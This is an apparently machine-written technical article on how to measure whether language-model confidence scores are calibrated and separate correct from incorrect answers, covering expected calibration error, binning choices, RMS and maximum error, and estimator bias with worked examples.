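# Measuring whether language-model confidence scores separate correct from incorrect answers: expected calibration error, Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics and their limits

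## Confidence scores, correctness labels and the two questions asked of them

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write wrong answers about as fluently as right ones. To help users and other software decide how far to rely on an answer, engineers attach a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 meant to indicate how likely the answer is to be correct. They can ask the model for the score directly, or ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives that answer.

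Researchers ask two questions about confidence scores. The first is whether the scores match accuracy, so that answers with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), an average gap between confidence and accuracy. The second is whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. One measure of this is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, which compares the distributions of scores in the two groups. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Accuracy is not a substitute for either. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 frontier models to state their confidence and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

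### Where the score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tries a range of prompts for this. The plainest tells the model to read the question and give an answer along with its confidence in that answer. A score obtained this way is called verbalised confidence. The method needs only the model's text output, so it works on closed commercial systems.

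Researchers ask models for their confidence in many ways. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, requested a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0, and used a program to extract the number after its label. For 331 of their 19,604 answers, the program found no label and took the first number between 0 and 1 in the output. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared several kinds of prompt. Some asked for the answer and the probability together, some asked for the probability in a second round, and others let the model choose a phrase such as "almost certain", which the researchers converted to a number using a survey of 123 people. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9, then averaged the ten digits,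 weighting each by the probability the model gave it. Verbalised scores tend to cluster on a few values and to change with the wording of the prompt.

Sampled confidence ignores what the model writes about itself and looks at how steadily it answers. The researcher puts the same question to the model $M$ times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and computes the share of the sampled answers $\hat{Y}_i$ that agree with the answer under test, $\tilde{Y}$:

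$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

If a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and answers Paris seven times, Rome twice and Berlin once, Paris scores 0.7. This score is noisy when there are few repeats, and it is distorted when answers are grouped badly. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked each question 100 times and grouped answers by matching strings. Tian and colleagues drew ten samples and had a language model judge which answers were equivalent. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had a strong model reduce every response to a short standard answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fell into one group. All three teams scored the most common answer, while the formula of Xiong and colleagues can also be applied to an answer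 fixed beforehand.

Researchers with access to a model's internal probabilities can skip both routes. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns each token a probability given everything before it. If $q_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th token, a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ has the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T$$

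A three-token answer with token probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36, their product. Since extra tokens can only lower the product, many studies use the geometric mean, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, which here is 0.71. Both scores apply to one exact wording, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" have different probabilities even though they give the same answer. The scores also depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the prompt used to compute the probabilities. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

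Asking a model whether its own answer is true avoids the paraphrase problem, because the score depends on a single choice between two options, however long the answer is. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They called the probability the model gave to "True" P(True). Without examples in the prompt, the method worked poorly, and typical answers got a P(True) close to 0.5. Adding worked examples improved calibration, and on short-answer tasks, so did first showing the model five of its own sampled answers. For commercial models that don't provide token probabilities, Tian and colleagues estimated the same quantity by sampling the true-or-false verdict.

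Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's token probabilities may match its accuracy while its stated confidence does not, or the reverse, so evaluators have to specify which score they are testing.

### How answers get their labels

The other half of the data is the correctness label, which is 1 if the grader accepts the answer and 0 if not. Graders check the final result in mathematics and run unit tests in programming. They have to compare a free-form answer with a reference answer, and crude comparison rules make many mistakes. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people judge 141 answers to factual questions, and the judges accepted 115. Exact string matching rejected 48 of those 115. A looser rule, which accepts any answer containing the reference,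 rejected only 19 of them but accepted 2 of the 26 answers the judges had rejected.

Such mistakes lower measured accuracy and also bias comparisons between scoring methods. When a correct answer is labelled 0, a high score looks like overconfidence, so the method that gave the answer a lower score looks better. Feng and colleagues compared the models' stated confidence with replacement scores that they had fitted and chosen using exact-match labels. They used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and label. The replacements were 0.239 better than stated confidence under exact-match labels but 0.103 worse under human labels for the same answers. On 144 new answers, the replacements were only 0.017 worse under human labels, with an interval that includes zero. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, although the mechanism follows from the Brier score's formula.

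Many evaluations now use another language model to grade answers. For OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT classify each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and found two disagreements when they read 300 responses themselves. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) also reports that model judges agree with human annotators better than word-overlap rules do, since those rules depend heavily on where the researcher sets the cut-off. Model judges are less reliable when the list of reference answers is incomplete. In a later and larger test by Feng and colleagues, a yes-or-no model judge that saw only the reference list rejected about a fifth of the correct answers. Wei and colleagues aimed for questions with a single indisputable answer, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

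A response such as "I don't know" fits neither the correct nor the incorrect label. The evaluator can drop it or count it as a failure, and this choice can change the results. When Feng and colleagues counted the 32 abstentions in their fresh set as failures, the deficit grew from 0.017 to 0.051 and its interval no longer included zero.

The share of all answers with label 1 is the base rate, $\pi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$, which is the model's accuracy on that question set. Grading errors shift it predictably. For example, the illustrative judge in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. With that judge, a model with a true accuracy of 0.90 appears to reach 0.84 (0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30), and a model with a true accuracy of 0.30 appears to reach 0.48. The total can be corrected by having people label a sample and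 using it to estimate the judge's two error rates.

Once the answers are labelled, measures of calibration and separation use only a list of pairs $(c_1, y_1), \dots, (c_n, y_n)$, where $c_i$ is the confidence score for answer $i$ and $y_i$ is its correctness label. They don't use the questions, the wording of the answers or the identity of the model. They also treat a stated confidence of 0.7 the same as a 0.7 that comes from seven matching samples out of ten.

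The score and the label must refer to the same answer, a condition Kim and Kang call the alignment rule. When they deliberately broke this rule by scoring the reference answer instead of the model's own, the average token score fell by 0.458 under the prompt that had produced the model's answers. With sampled confidence, "the same answer" can mean a group of responses that share a meaning, and *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) defines its score-label pairs this way.

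### Two ways to read one table

In the following invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, a base rate of 0.70. It gives each answer one of four confidence scores.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Incorrect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 45 | 55 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 110 | 90 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 400 | 260 | 140 | 0.65 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 285 | 15 | 0.95 |
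| All | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 0.70 |

Calibration is agreement between the first column and the last. Write $C$ for the score of a randomly chosen answer and $Y$ for its label. The scores are perfectly calibrated if

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c$$

for every value $c$ that occurs. The model in the table misses this in every row. At 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80 it is overconfident, because fewer answers are right than the score promises, and at 0.85 it is underconfident. The definition applies to groups of answers, since any single answer is either right or wrong. It also holds or fails for a particular set of questions. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model on trivia to predict whether it could answer a question, and its predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia and often poorly calibrated on other tasks.

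The columns show separation, which is the degree to which correct answers get different, and higher, scores than incorrect ones. The top score of 0.85, for example, went to 285 of the 700 correct answers and to only 15 of the 300 incorrect ones. Many papers call separation "discrimination", and psychologists call it "metacognitive sensitivity".

Expressing separation in symbols requires the cumulative distribution, which gives, for each confidence value, the share of a group's answers with that score or a lower one. Of the 300 incorrect answers in the table, 55 have a score of 0.50 or less, 145 have 0.70 or less, 285 have 0.80 or less and all 300 have 0.85 or less, so their cumulative distribution at those four values is 0.18, 0.48, 0.95 and 1.

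Let $F_0(t) = P(C \le t \mid Y = 0)$ be the cumulative distribution of confidence scores for incorrect answers and $F_1(t) = P(C \le t \mid Y = 1)$ the one for correct answers. If the two coincide, the score does not separate the groups. If $F_0$ lies above $F_1$, incorrect answers tend to have lower scores than correct ones, as they should.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated without separating correct from incorrect answers, and the reverse is also true. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes someone who gives 100% confidence to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one, so separation is perfect but calibration is terrible. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right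 60% of the time, so calibration is perfect but there is no separation.

### Which decisions need which

Anyone who uses the score to estimate risk needs it to be calibrated. Suppose a wrong answer costs $10 and a human check, which always catches the error, costs $2.50. A score of 0.80 implies a risk of 0.20 and an expected loss of $2, so checking appears to cost more than it saves. But the true risk in that row of the table is 0.35, which makes the expected loss $3.50. Skipping the checks on those 400 answers costs $1,400 in errors, while checking them all would cost $1,000.

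*Beyond Ranking* (2026) tests models that return a probability that a document is relevant to a search query, and uses the calibrated probabilities to decide how many documents to show. For one commercial model, Jev, this rule reached an F1 score (which penalises both missed and irrelevant documents) of 0.638 without a tuned cut-off. A cut-off tuned on labelled data reached 0.630, and always showing ten documents reached 0.506. A ranking alone could not have set the number of documents, because it puts them in order without estimating how many are relevant.

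Ranking answers for human review, by contrast, depends only on the order of the scores. A reviewer with time for 300 of the 1,000 answers would start with the lowest scores. The 0.50 and 0.70 rows contain 300 answers, 145 of them wrong, whereas a random 300 would include about 90 wrong answers. If the model had given scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in place of its four scores, in the same order, the reviewer would have read the same answers.

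Abstaining also depends on separation. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and had it withhold its least confident answers until only 5% of those it still gave were wrong. In doing so, it withheld 52% of its correct answers. The simulated score had an AUROC of 0.71, where AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random incorrect one, with ties counted as half. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work on realistic factual questions, the model still withheld about 28% of its correct answers. That share fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

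*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) argues that when some errors are more serious than others, the score needs to separate the answers on which mistakes are serious. If it doesn't, moving the threshold or rescaling the scores cannot recover the distinction. In the table, 140 wrong answers and 260 right ones share the score 0.80, so any rule that uses only the score must treat all 400 alike.

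## How expected calibration error is calculated

In the example of 1,000 answers, the four scores differ from the observed accuracy by between 0.05 and 0.15. Expected calibration error is the average of such gaps, ignoring their direction. Evaluators have to make several choices when calculating it, and these can change the result as much as switching models would.

### The definition and why it needs an estimate

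For a randomly chosen answer with score $C$ and label $Y$,

$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lvert P(Y = 1 \mid C) - C \rvert\,\big]$$

The term between the bars is the gap between a score and the accuracy of answers with that score. The expectation averages over the scores the model gives, so a gap at a common score counts more than the same gap at a rare one. ECE is 0 for perfectly calibrated scores and 1 for a model that gives every answer a score of 1 and gets every answer wrong. Many papers multiply ECE by 100.

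Evaluators can't compute this directly, because they don't know $P(Y = 1 \mid C = c)$. They have only a finite list of answers, each right or wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that no finite sample can supply the probability at every value of a continuous score. A score built from token probabilities, such as 0.7134, will probably occur only once, so the observed accuracy at that score is either 0% or 100%.

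Treating the average distance between each score and its label (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) as the ECE would make well-calibrated scores look poorly calibrated. Suppose a model's scores all lie very close to 0.7 and it is right 70% of the time. Its true ECE is about 0, but the average distance is 0.42 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7).

Evaluators therefore group answers with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the proportion of its answers that are correct. The result is still usually called expected calibration error, but the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) prefers "estimated calibration error" because the value is calculated from a sample.

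### The binned estimator

The evaluator divides the range from 0 to 1 into $B$ bins, usually of equal width, and puts each answer into the bin that contains its score. For bin $b$, let $n_b$ be the number of answers, $\text{conf}(b)$ their mean score and $\text{acc}(b)$ the share that are correct. With $n$ answers in all,

$$\widehat{\text{ECE}} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big\lvert \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \big\rvert$$

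Expected calibration error can also be calculated from counts. The sum of the scores in a bin is the number of answers that should be correct if the scores are calibrated. The error is the absolute difference between that number and the number actually correct, summed over all bins and divided by $n$, the total number of answers. Empty bins add nothing to the sum. For example, if a bin holds 200 answers, each with a score of 0.70, then 140 should be correct. If only 110 are, the bin adds 30 to the sum.

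A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence, and perfectly calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. In the example, the points for 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80 are below the diagonal (overconfident) and the point for 0.85 is above it. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many answers are in each bin, so a large gap may come from only a handful of answers. For this reason, many authors add a histogram of the scores. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020) redraws the diagram from 20 resampled copies of the data to show how far the points could move by chance.

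Some diagrams compare accuracy with the midpoint of the bin instead of the mean score inside it. *MedML*, a study that predicts hospital admission for children with COVID-19, interprets its diagram this way, although its ECE formula uses the mean. Midpoints mislead when scores are at the edge of a bin. For example, if answers with a score of 0.50 have an accuracy of 0.45, the actual gap is 0.05. In a bin from 0.4 to 0.5, the midpoint is 0.45, so the answers look perfectly calibrated. In a bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the midpoint is 0.55, so the gap looks twice as large as it is.

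The estimator is older than language models. Naeini and colleagues used ten bins in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014), but later papers usually credit ECE to a 2015 paper by Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht. According to *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), the 2015 paper left it unclear how to form the bins. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width and reported results with 15 bins. They applied the measure to image and document classifiers, using the probability of the predicted class as the score. A 110-layer image network had an ECE of 16.5% on images from 100 classes. For a language model, the evaluator replaces the class probability with the stated or sampled confidence but uses the same formula.

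Ten to twenty equal-width bins are now standard. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used 10, and Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) used 20 in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. The *calibration error* function in TorchMetrics, a Python library for scoring models, defaults to 15, and PyHealth, a library for medical models, defaults to 20. The number is a compromise because wide bins hide differences among the scores inside them, while narrow bins hold so few answers that chance errors in their accuracies raise the estimate.

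### Which bin gets a score of 0.80?

With ten equal-width bins, a confidence of 0.80 falls on the boundary between two bins. Guo and colleagues include the upper edge of each bin, so 0.80 goes in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) and *MedML* include the lower edge, so 0.80 goes in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, along with the 0.85 in the example.

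| Scores in the bin | Answers | Correct answers implied | Correct answers found | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 140 | 110 | 30 |
| 0.80 | 400 | 320 | 260 | 60 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 255 | 285 | 30 |
| 0.80 and 0.85 together | 700 | 575 | 545 | 30 |

If bins include their upper edge, each of the four confidence values has its own bin. The differences of 5, 30, 60 and 30 add up to 125, and dividing by 1,000 answers gives an ECE of 0.125. If bins include their lower edge, 0.80 and 0.85 share a bin, so the last row of the table replaces the two above it. There are 60 fewer correct answers than expected at 0.80 and 30 more than expected at 0.85, so the combined difference is 30. The total falls to 65, and ECE is 0.065.

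Both calculations use the same answers, scores and labels, yet one result is almost twice the other. A competing model with an ECE of 0.09 under both rules would look better than this one under the first rule and worse under the second.

Merging two bins lowers ECE if one is overconfident and the other underconfident, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Of the two results, 0.125 therefore describes these data more faithfully, since grouping the answers by their exact score would give the same value.

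The rule for scores on a bin edge hardly mattered for the image classifiers of 2017, because a network's probabilities almost never fall exactly on an edge. Stated confidence often does, since models often give round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9. If bins include their lower edge, scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 all share the last bin, but if they include their upper edge, 0.90 falls into the bin below. For sampled confidence with ten repeats, every possible score is a multiple of 0.1 and so lies on an edge. Most values then get their own bin under either rule, and the rules differ at the two ends of the scale.

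If each bin includes only its upper edge, a score of 0 belongs to no bin. The same happens to a score of 1 if each bin includes only its lower edge. The 2022 paper extends its last bin by an infinitesimal amount to include 1. Without such a fix, a program could silently drop every answer with a confidence score of 100%.

Changing the number of bins sometimes helps. With 15 bins, 0.80 is still an edge (12/15), and the example again gives an ECE of 0.125 or 0.065, depending on the rule. With 20 bins, 0.80 and 0.85 are in separate bins under both rules, so ECE is 0.125 either way. Rounding can also put a score in the wrong bin. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 7 × 0.1 comes out slightly above 0.7, so a program that calculates its edges by multiplication and includes lower edges will put a score of 0.7 one bin too low.

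Readers often can't tell which rule produced a figure. ffrench-Constant and colleagues define ECE with ten equal-width bins but give no edge rule. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE on scientific claims from 23.53 for stated confidence to 12.91. It cites Guo and colleagues for the measure but gives no bin count beside the figures. A different rule would probably change the second decimal place, though a difference this large may well remain.

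### Squaring the gaps or taking the largest

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares each bin's gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big(\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. In the example, the four gaps are similar in size, so the RMS calibration error, 0.129 if bins include their upper edge, is only slightly higher than the ECE of 0.125. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on making image classifiers more robust, notes that the squared form is theoretically attractive because the square of the true RMS calibration error is one of two parts that add up to the Brier score.

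The two averages differ more when a minority of answers have badly wrong scores. Han, Lee and colleagues tested the reasoning model o3 on simple mathematics problems in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini* (2025). The model got 96.7% right with a mean confidence of 84%, a gap of about 13 points, but its RMS calibration error was 24%. Some of its correct answers had very low scores. When the researchers also asked it to explain its confidence score, no scores fell below 50% and the RMS error dropped to 9%, while accuracy barely changed.

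Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, $\max_b \lvert \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \rvert$. It is 0.15 in the example. Guo and colleagues recommend it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. However, it ignores the number of answers in the bin. Adding a single wrong answer with a score of 0.95 to the 1,000 would raise maximum calibration error to 0.95, while raising ECE by less than 0.001.

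### Bins with equal numbers of answers

Equal-width bins can leave most of the scale empty and put most of the answers into one or two bins. The alternative is to sort the answers by score and divide them into bins with the same number of answers, which makes the bins narrower where scores are more common. Each bin's accuracy is then about equally reliable. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* uses 15 such bins because equal widths left its high-confidence bins empty.

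*AssertBench* (2025), which tests whether models stand by facts that a user disputes, includes its code for calculating calibration error. The program sorts the answers by confidence, starts a new bin every 50 answers and adds any leftovers to the last bin. It can return the average, root-mean-square (RMS) or maximum gap between confidence and accuracy, so the binning method can be chosen separately from the way the gaps are combined.

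The best-known use of equal-count bins for language models is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the developers ask each model for a confidence from 0% to 100% and report RMS calibration error, using code from an earlier paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. The leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, specifies that code's default settings. In pytorch-ood's port of Hendrycks's function (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*), the default is 100 answers per bin, the size *AugMix* also used, so a full run of HLE should have 25 bins. Calibration errors on the leaderboard range from 20% to 89%.

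Other papers that follow HLE don't all bin answers the same way. Matta and colleagues cite HLE for the measure but calculate it with 20 equal-width bins. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of automated proofs in theoretical computer science, keeps the equal-count method but sets the bin size to 40 for its 398 problems. If leftover answers are added to the last bin, as in *AssertBench*, this makes nine bins, with 78 answers in the last. The three sets of results use the same name and formula, but a difference of a few points between them could come from the binning.

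Equal-count bins avoid the problem of edges, but they can separate answers with tied scores. In the example, bins of 100 would split the 400 answers with a score of 0.80 into four groups, and the scores don't determine which answer goes in which group. If correct and incorrect answers with the same score are evenly mixed, every group has the accuracy of its row, and ECE is still 0.125. If the sorted list puts the correct ones first, the four groups at 0.80 have accuracies of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0. With the other rows split in the same way, ECE is 0.265. That is an extreme case, but a file that groups questions by subject or difficulty could produce a milder version. Shuffling the answers before sorting largely prevents this, and keeping tied scores in one bin prevents it entirely.

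### The signed gap between confidence and accuracy

The simplest summary of calibration needs no bins. The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)$$

It is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence, whereas ECE and its variants don't distinguish between the two. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report it for each type of question. Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of the two best Brier scores in their study, was underconfident on all four types. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the worst Brier score, was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions but slightly underconfident on questions it had no way of answering.

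In the example, mean confidence is 0.765 and accuracy is 0.70, so the signed gap is 0.065, which equals the ECE when bins include their lower edges. The signed gap is the weighted sum of the bins' signed gaps, while ECE is the weighted sum of their absolute gaps. ECE therefore equals the absolute value of the signed gap when all nonzero bin gaps have the same sign, and is larger otherwise. With lower edges included, all three occupied bins are overconfident, so the two are equal. With upper edges included, three bins together have 95 fewer correct answers than their confidence implies and the fourth has 30 more, so ECE is (95 + 30)/1,000 = 0.125 and the signed gap is (95 − 30)/1,000 = 0.065.

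| Measure | Upper edge included | Lower edge included |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| ECE | 0.125 | 0.065 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.129 | 0.078 |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.150 | 0.150 |

If the sign of the gap is ignored, the values for any one set of bins stay the same or increase from the top of the table to the bottom.

On very hard questions, an overconfident model's confidence is likely to exceed its accuracy in every bin. ECE then equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so it adds no information to that signed gap. OpenAI's o1 came close to this on HLE, where Han and colleagues report a mean confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 8%, a gap of 85 percentage points.

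They also report an RMS calibration error of 83% for the same run. This is lower than the 85-point gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which is impossible if both figures cover the same answers. Their figures for o3-mini (80%, against a gap of about 83 points) and o4-mini (57%, against about 59) have the same problem. One possible cause is that the calibration code left out some answers. If the gap were the same in each of 25 equal bins, dropping one bin would lower the error from 85% to about 83%. The discrepancy is too small to affect the finding that these models were heavily overconfident. Readers can make the same check whenever mean confidence and accuracy are published next to a calibration error.

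## Estimation error in ECE and measures that avoid bins

An ECE calculated from a sample can be lower or higher than the model's true ECE, because wide bins lower the estimate and narrow bins raise it. Statisticians have proposed several corrections, and some measures don't use bins.

### How wide bins hide miscalibration

Let $r(c) = P(Y=1 \mid C=c) - c$ be the true gap at score $c$, positive for underconfidence and negative for overconfidence. The true ECE is the average of $|r(C)|$. A binned ECE averages $r$ within each bin and only then drops the sign. By the triangle inequality, a sum of numbers is never further from zero than the sum of their absolute values, so for each bin $b$

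$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(C)\,\mathbb{1}\{C \in b\}\big]\Big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,|r(C)|\,\mathbb{1}\{C \in b\}\big]$$

Adding this up over all bins shows that, with unlimited data, the binned ECE is at most the true ECE. It is lower whenever a bin mixes overconfident and underconfident scores, as the shared bin for 0.80 and 0.85 did in the example.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved this for every way of forming bins. They also showed that for any set of bins, there is a case in which the binned error is exactly 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. In each bin, the model's score is too high half the time and too low the other half.

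The effect is less extreme with real scores, but still visible. Kumar and colleagues took an image classifier, adjusted its scores to match its accuracy on one set of images, and measured the remaining RMS calibration error on 25,000 others. They estimated the error at about 0.02 with 15 bins, and at least twice that with finer bins. They report similar findings for ECE.

If a model uses only a few distinct scores, an evaluator can avoid cancellation by giving each score its own bin. In *Smooth ECE*, Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) call this very reasonable for a set of Finnish rain forecasts, which came only in multiples of 10%. A language model's stated confidence also often takes only a few values. Scores built from token probabilities take many more, so some cancellation is always possible when they are binned.

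### How thin bins create miscalibration by chance

Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated and a bin holds $n$ answers with accuracy $p$. The share of correct answers still varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a roughly normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, standard deviations. The bin therefore shows an expected gap of about

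$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and 1,000 answers in ten equal bins, each bin holds 100 answers and the expected gap is about 0.037. Every bin has the same expected gap, so the expected ECE is also 0.037, although the true ECE is 0. With 100 answers in total, each bin holds ten and the expected ECE rises to 0.12. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 100 questions would look about as poorly calibrated as the miscalibrated model in the example, whose ECE on 1,000 questions is 0.125.

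Halving this chance error takes four times as many answers. The error matters much less when the true gaps are large, because chance then shrinks a gap about as often as it widens one. If the accuracies in the example were the model's true accuracies, repeated samples of 1,000 answers would give an average ECE of about 0.126, compared with a true value of 0.125.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose scores were distributed like those of a real image classifier. Across a million samples of 200 answers each, the standard ECE estimate with 15 equal-width bins was systematically large, although the true error was zero. They also found that, with a 5% false-alarm rate, it took more than 10,000 answers to distinguish a model with a calibration error of two percentage points from a calibrated one.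 With fewer than 500 answers, only errors above ten points were reliably detectable. *TCSAlgBench*, with 398 problems, falls in that range.

Bins with equal numbers of answers did better than bins of equal width in these simulations, especially where most scores were close to 1.

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) proved in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* that if the number of answers per bin stays the same, the measured error stops falling at a "noise floor" above zero as questions are added. For calibrated scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, their formula gives a mean squared gap of $1/(6n)$ for bins of $n$ answers. With 100 answers per bin, as on Humanity's Last Exam, the RMS calibration error is unlikely to fall much below 0.04, however long the exam is.

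On that benchmark the floor hardly matters, because the lowest error on the leaderboard is 20%. When bins hold 100 answers, chance adds at most 0.0025 to the mean squared gap, which raises a true RMS error of 20% to at most 20.6%. But it could raise a true error of 2% to 5.4%, so if models become much better calibrated, chance will account for a larger share of the measured error.

### Subtracting the chance gap

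Where all the answers in a bin share one score, the expected squared gap is the true squared gap plus $p(1-p)/n$. The evaluator can estimate that extra term and subtract it:

$$\sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\left[\big(\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}(b)\,\big(1-\text{acc}(b)\big)}{n_b-1}\right]$$

Kumar and colleagues took this debiased estimator from weather forecasting. In the example, it lowers the mean squared gap from 0.01675 to 0.01598 and the RMS calibration error from 0.129 to 0.126. Most of the miscalibration remains, but the answers with a score of 0.50 no longer contribute to it. The model got 45 of those 100 answers right when its score implied 50, and chance alone typically produces a difference of that size.

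The correction is most useful with many bins. To estimate the squared error to within a fixed percentage, the uncorrected method needs answers roughly in proportion to the number of bins, while the debiased method needs them roughly in proportion to the square root of that number. With 100 times as many bins, the debiased method therefore needs about 10 times as many answers, compared with about 100 times as many for the uncorrected one. The proof requires every bin to receive at least half of an equal share of the answers, so it doesn't cover nearly empty bins.

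Debiasing gives a more accurate estimate of the binned scores' error, but it doesn't detect miscalibration that cancels out within a bin. It is also designed for squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. For ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, Kumar and colleagues offer a correction that worked well in their experiments but has no proof behind it. The debiased estimate can be negative when the scores are close to calibrated, which indicates that the sample contains no clear sign of miscalibration.

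Another remedy is to use separate data to find where the model is overconfident and to measure by how much. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) use four fifths of the answers to predict whether accuracy at each score is above or below the score. On the remaining fifth, they average $y_i - c_i$ where they predicted underconfidence and $c_i - y_i$ where they predicted overconfidence. They repeat this until every fifth has been tested. In the example, predicting the right direction at all four scores would give (5 + 30 + 60 + 30)/1,000, the same 0.125 as before. A wrong direction subtracts from the total, so the estimate does not exceed the true ECE on average.

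Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 yes-or-no classifiers for tabular data. To know the true error, they fitted a curve relating each classifier's scores to its accuracy and drew new labels from that curve. Most estimators that used the same answers for both steps overestimated ECE in 69% to 98% of the trials. The held-out versions overestimated it in only 13% to 34%, though the standard version typically recovered just 84% of the true value. Surprisingly, the accuracy of plain ECE with 15 equal-count bins was statistically indistinguishable from that of the standard held-out version. Most of the classifiers were nearly calibrated, with a median true ECE of 0.012, so these results are weak evidence of how the estimators would perform on badly overconfident language models.

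### Letting accuracy set the number of bins

Roelofs and colleagues proposed choosing the number of bins from the data. Their monotone sweep sorts the answers into two bins of equal size, then three, then four, and so on. It stops as soon as a bin of higher scores has a lower accuracy than the bin before it, and uses the previous number of bins.

The method assumes that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so any dip must be noise. Roelofs and colleagues argue that models trained to maximise likelihood should have this property, given enough data. That argument is reasonable for token probabilities, which training adjusts directly, but weaker for a stated confidence, which the model writes as text. If true accuracy does dip somewhere on the scale, the sweep may stop at two or three bins, where overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin and hide much of the calibration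 error.

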